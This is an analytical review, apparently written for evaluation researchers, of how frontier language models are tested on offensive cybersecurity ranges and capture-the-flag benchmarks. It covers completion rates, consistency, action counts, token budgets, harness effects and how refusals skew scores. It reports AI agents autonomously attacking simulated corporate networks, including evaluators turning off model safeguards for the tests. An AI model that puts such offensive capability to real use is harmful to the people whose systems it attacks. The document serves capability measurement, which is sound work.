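"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a 32-stage attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the stages as grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. In April 2026, AISI reported that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) completed it in 3 of 10 runs. No earlier model had completed it. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 runs. Epoch AI notes that the later checkpoint is the one Anthropic released to its partners, and that comparisons made with the early one caused some confusion about the model's strength.

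GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs according to The Decoder's first report, but in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May post. The reason for the difference is unclear. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but AISI's own text says only GPT-5.5.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the true completion rate:

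| Completions in 10 runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

Chance could easily explain why the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 6 of 10 runs and the earlier one only 3 of 10. If both had the same completion rate, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.37 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The later checkpoint would have needed nine completions to bring that probability below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that would take up to 8.4 billion tokens.

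Even the difference between the early checkpoint and Claude Opus 4.6, which completed none of its ten runs, isn't statistically clear from completions alone (p = 0.21). The stage averages help because they also count progress in failed runs. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 stages and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If three of the early checkpoint's runs completed all 32 stages, its other seven must have averaged about 18.

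It takes far fewer runs to detect a large gap between models than a small one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's harder Zero Energy range, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

A jump in completions on a range may also reflect a fairly modest improvement at each stage, because a long chain of stages magnifies small gains in consistency. If all 32 stages had the same chance of success and one failure ended the run, a 30% completion rate would require a 96.3% chance of success at each stage, because 0.963^32 is about 0.30. Doubling the completion rate to 60% would require 98.4%, which means cutting the failure rate per stage from 3.7% to 1.6%. The real range doesn't work quite like this, since agents can retry and some stages are much harder than others. At 96.3% per stage,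 this simple model also predicts an average of about 18 completed stages, fewer than the 22 that AISI observed.

### Success rates for individual challenges

Each model's solve rate on each challenge is the most direct way to separate consistency from coverage. Few sources publish these rates, and most that do report only a few runs per challenge or only one model.

AISI reports results for the six longest tasks in its time-horizon suite, each of which should take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. Both models are very consistent on these tasks, but AISI doesn't give matching figures for weaker models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

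Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* lists a pass rate for each task in a benchmark about analysing compiled programs, some with hidden backdoors. Opus 4.6 passed 65% of 98 runs across 33 tasks and ranked third of 26 models. It passed every run on many tasks, but there were only about three runs per task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would pass all three runs one time in eight.

Two runs per case are enough for a useful estimate of consistency when there are many cases. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an AI system could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, then repeated the test with identical settings. The system reproduced 56 flaws in the first run and 52 in the second. It reproduced 11 only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so it succeeded on 45 in both runs and 37 in neither.

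These counts show that the system reproduces most cases either nearly always or nearly never, so the 54% average doesn't describe a typical case. If every case had a 54% chance of success, the two runs should have disagreed on about 50 cases, but they disagreed on 18. When a case succeeded in one run, it succeeded in the other 83% of the time. The researchers then kept retrying the cases that had failed twice and gained only one more success, for a total of 64. The 54% average is therefore roughly the share of cases the system reproduced at least once (64%) multiplied by its success rate on those cases (84%).

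*Patch-to-PoC* repeated only one configuration, so it can't show whether a stronger model would be more consistent. The same calculation would work for any two models run twice on the same test. On the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a much larger benchmark of flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. With so many tasks, these averages are precise to within about 2 or 3 points. But Anthropic ran each model only once per task, so the results can't show how consistently either model solves the same task.

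Unequal numbers of runs can also make a comparison unfair. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 three times on each of 30 challenges, but ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only once on each. Its "Success (max)" figure counts challenges that an agent solved at least once. As with pass@k, extra runs raise that figure, which puts Claude Code at a disadvantage. The study also measures consistency separately for the agents with repeated runs, which avoids this problem when comparing those agents.

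Deciding what counts as the same challenge can also be hard. Anthropic gave models 50 categories of crash in the Firefox 147 web browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. It ran five trials per category, 250 in total. Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of trials, according to *Section 3*. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it had started from. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate of full control fell to 4.4%, but the share of trials with at least partial control stayed at about 85%.

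The 250 trials were thus closer to repeated attempts at two challenges than to a test of 50 different ones. Mythos Preview exploited those two very consistently, but was much less consistent at gaining full control through the others. It improved on Opus 4.6 in both consistency and coverage. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws to gain full control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

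*Capture the Flags* (2026) takes challenges from Cybench and a similar collection, Intercode, and rewrites their code without changing the underlying flaw. Each model gets five runs on each version, which separates random failures on identical attempts from failures that occur whenever the code looks different. A model that solves the original in all five runs but never solves the rewritten version isn't consistent in the sense that matters for real software.

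More runs per challenge would also help. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gave each model 100 independent runs against one deliberately vulnerable machine. It found no repeated trials under identical conditions in the earlier studies it reviewed. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a success rate is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 30 for ten runs. But every run targeted the same machine, which had three known weaknesses, so the results give little idea of how consistent the models would be on harder targets.

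## Do stronger models need fewer actions?

Stronger models sometimes need less effort to solve a security task, but the published evidence doesn't establish this as a general rule. On AISI's hardest cyber range, the newer of two OpenAI models typically finished in a little over a third of the time the older one took, and both solved the range in every run they completed. Other studies found no such pattern, or the opposite one. In one study of ten models with a limit of 60 actions, the models that got further mostly took more actions, probably because some weaker models stopped early.

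### How averages mislead

Suppose a strong model solves five easy challenges in 10 actions each and five hard ones in 50 actions each. A weak model solves only the easy five, in 15 actions each. The strong model averages 30 actions per success and the weak model averages 15. The weak model therefore looks twice as efficient, although the strong model used fewer actions on every challenge both solved.

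This is a selection problem, like the one that can make a stronger model look less consistent. The model that solves harder challenges gets a higher average number of actions.

A limit on the number of actions causes a different distortion because it removes the slow successes. Suppose that every action has a fixed chance *q* of solving the challenge, and that each run stops after *c* actions. The average length of the successful runs is then

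1/q − c(1 − q)^c / (1 − (1 − q)^c)

If *q* is 5% for a strong model and 2% for a weak one, they need 20 and 50 actions on average when there is no limit. Limits shrink that difference:

| Limit on actions | Strong model: runs solved | Weak model: runs solved | Strong model: average actions per solved run | Weak model: average actions per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20 | 50 |
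| 60 | 95% | 70% | 17.1 | 24.6 |
| 15 | 54% | 26% | 7.1 | 7.6 |

With a limit of 15 actions, as in the main 2024 Cybench runs, the two models look almost equally fast. The weak model still needs 2.5 times as many actions, but its only successes are the runs in which it happened to finish early.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest remedy is to compare only the challenges that both models solved. In the opening example this gives 10 actions against 15, which is correct. But the shared challenges tend to be easy, so the comparison may not hold for harder challenges. It also works best when both models solve the shared challenges nearly every time. If the weak model solved one in only two runs out of ten, those two runs were probably unusually short.

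Another option is to divide all of a model's actions, including those in failed runs, by its number of successes. In the fixed-chance example, this removes the effect of the limit. With a limit of 15, the weak model averages 13.1 actions per run and solves 26% of its runs, which works out to 50 actions per success.

This measure rewards giving up early. In the opening example, the strong model uses 300 actions for ten successes, or 30 per success. If the weak model spends 60 actions on each hard challenge before failing, it uses 375 actions for five successes, or 75 per success. If it gives up on each hard challenge after five actions, it uses only 100, or 20 per success. The weak model solves the same five challenges either way, but giving up early makes it look more efficient than the strong model.

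Survival curves deal with this better. Medical researchers use them to follow patients when a study ends before everyone has recovered or died. Here the curve gives the share of runs that are still unsolved after each number of actions:

share unsolved = product of (1 − d/n) over each point at which a run succeeds

where *n* is the number of runs still going just before that point and *d* is the number that succeed there. Suppose a model makes ten runs at one challenge, with a limit of 60 actions. Two runs succeed after 10 actions, so the share unsolved is 0.8. A server fault ends another run after 20 actions, which leaves seven. One of those succeeds after 30 actions, and the share becomes 0.8 × 6/7, or 0.69. The other six reach the limit. The estimate is therefore that the model solves the challenge within 60 actions 31% of the time. The interrupted run counts for as long as it lasted,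 and the six that reached the limit count as needing more than 60 actions.

The method assumes that a run's chance of success is unrelated to why it ended early. That is reasonable when a server fault ends the run, but not when the model gives up, since it was probably doing badly. Researchers should count a run the model gave up on as unsolved up to the limit.

Survival curves also work for the opening example, if each challenge counts as one run. After any given number of actions, the strong model has solved at least as many challenges as the weak one. It has solved five of the ten after 10 actions and all ten after 50, while the weak model has solved five after 15 actions and solves no more after that.

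### Choosing among 40 targets

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and left each model to find the targets and decide which to pursue. It counted rounds (steps of interaction) and set fixed limits on rounds and cost for each target.

| Model | Average rounds | Correct flags (of 40) | Targets explored | Average time | Average cost |
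|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | 7 | 31 | 13 min | $5.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 | 5 | 29 | 18 min | $5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 116 | 8 | 40 | 44 min | $2.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 230 | 7 | 40 | 27 min | $4.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 315 | 11 | 40 | 40 min | $3.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 346 | 5 | 40 | 19 min | $2.05 |

Gemini 3 Pro used nearly eight times as many rounds as Opus 4.5 and found four more flags. Across the six models, the number of rounds was almost unrelated to the number of correct flags, with a rank correlation of about 0.06.

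It is unclear whether the averages cover every target a model explored or only the ones it solved. If they cover every explored target, Opus 4.5 was far more efficient, using about 180 rounds per correct flag compared with about 1,150 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, Opus 4.5 never tried nine of the targets, and some of Gemini 3 Pro's extra flags may have come from those. If the averages cover only solved targets, the selection problem applies directly, because Gemini 3 Pro's runs may have been longer because it solved harder targets.

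The harness also affects the number of rounds. It assigns a chain of short-lived agents to each target, and each agent reviews its own progress after using 50% and 80% of its budget. An agent that rates its progress as good can request more budget, up to four times. The harness abandons a target if several attempts produce no finding of at least medium severity. A model that rates its own findings highly therefore tends to get longer runs than an equally skilled model that rates its findings lower.

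Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4 make a better comparison. Both come from Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 is newer and generally more capable. They explored about the same number of targets, and the harness started 141 agents for each. Opus 4.5 found seven flags to Sonnet 4's five and used about a third as many rounds, which fits the idea that stronger models need fewer actions. But the two may not have solved the same targets, and Rani and colleagues leave tests of repeated runs to later work, so a single lucky session could account for some of the gap.

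Rani and colleagues rightly plot the rounds separately for solved targets and dead ends. They report that Opus 4.5's runs varied less in length than the other models' runs. But some of their other figures conflict. In the text, they write that Opus 4.5 had no wrong flags, but their results list one wrong flag out of eight. They also report a 64.5% success rate for Gemini 3 Pro on the targets it explored, but 11 correct flags from 40 targets is 27.5%.

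### When a low count means giving up

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, ran ten models on ten challenges, three times each, with a limit of 60 actions per run. Their benchmark, DeepRed, gives each agent one virtual machine to work from and another to attack, and awards partial credit for reaching checkpoints such as gaining a first foothold on the target. Below, "completion" means the average share of checkpoints reached.

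| Model | Average actions | Tokens per challenge (millions) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 57.0 | 31.9 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 59.9 | 43.7 | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | 53.2 | 56.0 | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 59.7 | 58.1 | 20% |
| Palmyra X5 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.9 | 28.7 | 16% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 55.4 | 46.4 | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 23.1 | 8.8 | 12% |
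| Qwen3-Next 80B | 31.0 | 16.6 | 12% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 43.6 | 18.8 | 5% |

The models that reached more checkpoints usually took more actions, with a rank correlation of about 0.71. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models needed fewer actions.

These figures, however, average the actions in all runs, including failed ones. In preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a short run usually means that the agent stopped without finishing. Grok Code Fast 1 averaged 23.1 actions, so at most 39% of its runs can have reached the limit of 60. At least 61% ended early, and with completion at 12%, few of those can have been quick successes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues observed that some agents gave up prematurely, while others gained access as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without first obtaining the administrator rights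 they needed.

MiniMax-M1 averaged 59.9 actions, which means that almost every run hit the limit. Its average therefore reflects the limit rather than how many actions the model needed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was also close to the limit, at 57.0.

Dividing completion by actions doesn't fix this. GPT-5.1 Codex Max gains about 0.61 percentage points per action and Grok Code Fast 1 gains 0.52, so they look almost equally efficient. But agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions and then tended to get lost. A model that stops after 23 actions therefore keeps most of its gains and avoids the unproductive part of the run.

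The token counts slightly support the claim about efficiency. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the best model, got further than MiniMax-M1, MiMo-V2 Flash and Devstral 2512 while using fewer tokens and about as many actions, so it made more progress per token and per action.

A single action in DeepRed can also include several commands, because the harness lets a model run them from a short Python program. Familiarity with the challenges may also affect the number of actions, since some have published solutions that could have been in the training data.

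The checkpoints allow a much better comparison. For each checkpoint, a researcher could record how many actions each model took to reach it and treat runs that never reached it as unfinished. This would compare the models over the same stretch of work without requiring any of them to complete a whole challenge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues have published their evaluation logs, so other researchers could try this without paying for new runs.

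### Two models that both finish

AISI's Zero Energy range avoids much of the selection problem, because two of the tested models solved it in every completed run. The range, which AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

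The medians below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which reports on AISI's technical paper.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's median time was 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, and its median cost was 2.6 times as high. This is the clearest evidence that a newer model can be faster as well as more successful, because both models faced the same task and neither median excludes failed attempts that might have been slower. However, the comparison covers only one task and one developer. Linking the gain to general capability would also require a general score for each model, since the newer version may have improved mainly at security.

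Mathur reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Its absence has a limited effect on the median, which is the sixth-fastest of the other 11 runs. A twelfth result, however extreme, would move the median at most halfway towards the fifth-fastest or seventh-fastest run, but could move an average much further. Random faults are also more likely to interrupt long runs than short ones, so the missing run was probably slower than usual. If so, including it would raise GPT-6 Astra's median and widen the gap.

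Times on the range also vary widely between runs of the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. With 12 runs, a 96% confidence interval for the true median extends from the third-fastest run to the third-slowest, which could be wide. A 2.8-fold gap seems unlikely to be due to chance, but a proper test would need the time of every run.

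GPT-5.6 Sol has no median because it never finished. Leaving it out of a comparison of speed would hide the biggest difference between the three models, but a survival curve could include it. After 15.4 hours, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had succeeded, along with at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 and none of Sol's. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might solve the range with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Sol's failures therefore show only that it needed more than it was given.

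Some of AISI's other caveats affect the times directly. A fault in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, so they could skip part of the intended attack. Both Astra models had this advantage, so it probably distorts their times more than the comparison between them. A run from the intended starting point could take much longer. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

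The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team or other active response to intrusions, so agents lost nothing by being easy to notice. Against real defenders, a careful agent might need more actions than a reckless one and still do better. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

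However, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better harness or a human guiding the agent could improve them. These changes might shorten both models' runs, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

### Why hours and dollars are not actions

The Zero Energy medians are in hours and dollars, and neither converts directly into actions. Time depends on how fast the developer's servers produce text and how long each command takes to run. For example, an agent that starts a slow scan and waits two hours for it has used one action.

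In CTFExplorer, models that used fewer rounds were sometimes slower and tended to cost more. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a third as many rounds as Qwen 3.5 but took more than twice as long, and the two cost almost the same. Opus 4.5 used the fewest rounds and was the fastest, but it had the highest average cost. Across the six models, the rank correlation between rounds and cost is about −0.66.

Price differences explain some of this. AISI's dollar figures are based on the models' public prices, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and developers can change those prices at any time. Prices also vary by model size. For example, OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol* gives their prices per million tokens as $5, $2.50 and $1 for text the model reads, and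 $30, $15 and $6 for text it writes. An identical run would cost five times as much on Sol as on Luna.

Cost can also rise faster than the number of actions. Many harnesses send the model the full history of a run each time it acts. If every action adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 actions and about 5 million over 100, so doubling the number of actions nearly quadruples the cost. If Zero Energy's costs grew this way and both models had the same prices, GPT-6 Astra's 2.6-fold higher cost would imply only about 1.6 times as many actions. Harnesses often shorten the history during long runs, though, which would bring the ratio of actions closer to 2.6.

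The two Zero Energy measures, hours and dollars, don't provide independent evidence either. Both medians and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run work out to between $9 and $11 per hour, so the dollar figures add little to the hours.

Comparing token counts avoids the problem of prices, but the comparison is fair only if the models have similar success. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in a browser component, with about a third of the output tokens. Equal scores make the comparison fairer, but the models may still have solved different tasks, and OpenAI is describing its own product.

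Users also partly control how much effort a model spends. On ExploitGym, another benchmark for exploiting flaws, all three GPT-5.6 models did better at higher reasoning effort. A model run at low effort could look efficient on easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Comparing models at several effort levels would show how many tokens or actions each needs to reach the same success rate.

The best tests for comparing effort are therefore ones that both models nearly always pass. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports two sets of individual challenges that come close. On simulated network attacks, the average success rate was 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the rates were 100% and 85%. Selection would have little effect on action counts from the network challenges, because Sol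 failed only 6% of the time. On evading detection, the two models succeeded at almost the same rate, 52% and 51%, but because each failed about half the time, anyone comparing their action counts would first have to check that they solved the same challenges.

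## What besides model ability could produce the same pattern?

Stronger models could appear better at security tasks partly because of how researchers test them. Newer models often get a larger token budget and better software around them, and their training data is more likely to include the solutions. These advantages can raise scores, make successes more consistent and shorten runs even if the underlying ability stays the same. Other test conditions can make stronger models look worse. A tight token budget hides some of what the newest models can do, and safety filters can reduce a very capable model's score to zero.

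The rise in the number of challenges solved still seems to reflect model ability despite these objections, because newer models do better than older ones with the same budget or the same harness, and on private challenges. The evidence for greater consistency and fewer actions is weaker, because one study produced both by changing only the harness.

### Token budgets

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured time horizons on 291 security tasks with the help of ten security professionals. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from two million to ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's estimate that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. At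 that pace, it would take about ten months of new models to match the increase from the larger budget.

Some of that gain may have come from a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. With a retry, a model reaches 50% on tasks that it solves only 29% of the time in one attempt, because 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. If success follows an S-shaped curve and falls from 50% to 38% when task length doubles, an independent retry would lift the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, even with no increase in the token budget. If success falls to 27% instead, the retry would lift the horizon to 5.7 hours. The real effect is probably smaller, since repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Rerunning every task with the larger budget, including those already solved, would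 avoid the problem.

A fixed token budget can also favour one model over another, because some models use more tokens per action. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of solving a challenge with every action, but one uses 20,000 tokens per action and the other uses 50,000. A budget of two million tokens gives them 100 and 40 actions, so they succeed in 87% and 55% of runs. With ten million tokens, both succeed in at least 98%. Since their actions are equally likely to succeed, the 32-point gap at the smaller budget comes entirely from the difference in tokens per action.

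Limits in dollars favour cheap models instead. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per run for most of them. Their total costs imply that a dollar bought about 57 tool calls from GPT-5.5 and about 346 from DeepSeek v4 Flash. DeepSeek needed the extra calls, averaging 145 per run compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek succeeded in 86% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 76%. With a limit of $0.80, DeepSeek's success rate would also have been 76%. The 15-response limit from the original Cybench runs would probably have reduced it far more.

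Larger budgets also help newer models more than older ones, though both gain, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular tested models released through November 2025 on their private challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

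A low token limit for every model narrows the measured gap between old and new models. AISI accepts this bias when it estimates time horizons for security tasks, keeping the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Comparing an old model's score under a low limit with a new model's score under a high one widens the gap instead.

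On AISI's cyber ranges, the token budget matters less than the model. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed stages by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average on "The Last Ones" rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 stages for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. A larger budget therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

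Extra time can also let a model complete an attack it would otherwise leave unfinished. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, gave Claude Mythos 5 two hours per task and then repeated the whole benchmark with 16 hours. The model failed 443 tasks in the short runs and solved 57 of those in the long ones. On about 49 of the 57, it had found the weakness within two hours and needed the rest of the time mainly to build or finish the attack. Scores under a short limit therefore partly reflect how fast a model can carry out an idea.

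Researchers can remove most of these biases by giving every model a large budget and recording when each success occurs. They can then calculate the success rate at every smaller budget from the same runs, as Kassianik and colleagues did for DeepSeek's score at $0.80. The method works best if the agents don't know their budget, as in that study, because an agent that knew it was running out might behave differently. The cost is manageable for individual challenges, since AISI paid about $10 per run on average at 50 million tokens, and never more than $60.

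### Harnesses

A large budget helps only if the harness lets the model use it. AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed the earlier part of a run so the model could keep track of it. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness.

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* measured some of these effects directly. It tested ten models from seven providers on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 challenges from past competitions. It used a factorial design, varying several features of the setup in combination to separate their effects. Replacing ordinary Ubuntu Linux with Kali Linux, a version for security work with over 100 tools already installed, raised the agents' solve rate by 9.5 percentage points.

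Using Kali instead of Ubuntu raised scores by more than the gap between the two best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 at 59% and Gemini 3 Pro at 52%. If one researcher tested Gemini with Kali and another tested Claude with Ubuntu, Gemini could easily score higher. Other features had smaller or negative effects. Tips for each category of challenge and automatically written prompts often lowered scores when the agents already had good tools. Using different models to plan the attack and carry it out didn't meaningfully help. The scores also depended partly on how well each model worked with the tools and with its provider's interface, so they don't measure reasoning alone.

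Published comparisons of harnesses can contradict each other even on the same benchmark. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists scores on NYU CTF Bench of 19.0% for the D-CIPHER harness and 13.5% for EnIGMA. It treats the scores as directly comparable and attributes D-CIPHER's lead to its division of work among three agents. But when *CTFusion* (2026) ran both harnesses with the same three models, EnIGMA did better with every model. Its lead was 5.0 points with GPT-4.1 and 1.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so switching from D-CIPHER to EnIGMA widened GPT-4.1's lead over Claude by about three points.

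The number of usable challenges can also differ between studies. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that only 192 of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench would start. If a study counts the eight broken challenges in its total, no model can score above 96%. This affects every model in the study equally, but it distorts comparisons with studies that remove the broken challenges.

Kassianik and colleagues point to similar effects on InterCode-CTF, where Turtayev and colleagues of Palisade Research (2024) found that prompting, tools and repeated attempts could change scores substantially. Using such methods to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. It raises scores without changing the model, so it inflates the trend if researchers put more effort into eliciting each new release.

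*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* reports the most worrying result for claims about consistency and efficiency. It tested GPT-5 in three harnesses, running each three times on 30 web challenges. The simplest used a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject proposed actions, and the third also added a planner.

| GPT-5 harness | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps |
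|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 |

All three harnesses solved 19 challenges at least once. Over three runs of each of those challenges (57 attempts), the success rate rose from 79% to 93%, and the average number of steps fell by about a quarter. GPT-5 therefore became more consistent and apparently more efficient with no change in the model or in the number of challenges it solved.

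The drop in steps came almost entirely from failed runs. Successful runs took about 11 steps on average with every harness, and the planner mainly helped the agent stop sooner when an attack wasn't working. The step counts leave out the evaluator's calls. Although the full harness used fewer steps, its average run took longer, at 926 seconds compared with 337 for the single agent.

With the single-agent harness, GPT-4.1 solved nine challenges at least once and GPT-5 solved 19. In this study, the model determined how many challenges the agents could solve, and the harness affected how consistently they solved them. The consistency result comes from only 19 challenges, but it is enough to cast doubt on any comparison of consistency between models run in different harnesses.

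Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, also solved 19 challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, attempting each only once. The GPT-5 harnesses averaged 15 to 18 per run, so Claude Code did slightly better than the equal totals suggest. It also averaged 45.5 steps, far more than any of the specialised harnesses. Because both the model and the harness differed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

Other recent studies also can't separate the effect of a model from that of its harness. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) generally runs each model in its own developer's harness, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. It runs DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code too, because they have no harness of their own. This is a sensible way to test the products people use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares what people could do with chatbots from August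 2025 to what users of Claude Code can do now, and both the models and the harness improved in between.

Some harnesses also have their own budgets. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) includes one that stops at $10 or 100 turns and offers only a small set of tools, and another that lets the model use a command line freely. What counts as a turn also differs between its harnesses.

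Differences in setup can have a very large effect on scores. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94% of Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76%. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran those two models and four others on Cybench with D-CIPHER, and the median model found the flag in 36% of runs. The other models may account for part of the gap. But in at least one challenge, an agent couldn't connect to its target, and failures like that lower scores regardless of the model's ability.

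To separate the effect of model ability from that of the harness, researchers would need to run every model in every harness and compare models within each one. If the stronger model leads in several unrelated harnesses, the harness is unlikely to explain the lead.

### Refusals

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) found that smaller open-source models had limited offensive abilities, which fits the usual pattern of more capable models doing better on security tasks. Refusals can reverse that pattern because some of the most capable models also have the strictest safeguards. A refusal here means the model declines to continue or the provider's filter blocks its output.

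Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures in their Cybench results. The fourth column below is a calculation from their figures.

| Model | Success rate | Runs refused (of 117) | Success rate in the other runs | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 100% | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 86% | 144.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 87% | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 79% | 23.8 |
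| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 99% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | – | 0 |

The published success rates of the three GPT-5.6 models fall as size and price rise. Luna, the smallest, did best, and Sol, the largest, solved almost nothing. When refused runs are excluded, the larger models did better, as expected. Sol succeeded in all 11 of its remaining runs, Terra in 77 of 78, and Luna in 93 of 107.

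Leaving out refusals probably overstates the models' success rates. The refused runs may have involved harder challenges. The software also detected refusals by looking for phrases expressing apology or inability, so a model that tried, failed and apologised for not finding the flag could count as having refused. It is safer to calculate a range by counting every refused run first as a failure and then as a success. Luna's range is 79% to 88%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Sol's is 9% to 100%, and Fable 5's result gives no information about its ability.

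Refusals also distort measured efficiency, as giving up early does. Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run and had the lowest cost per solved challenge in the comparison, $0.42, because a refused run costs almost nothing.

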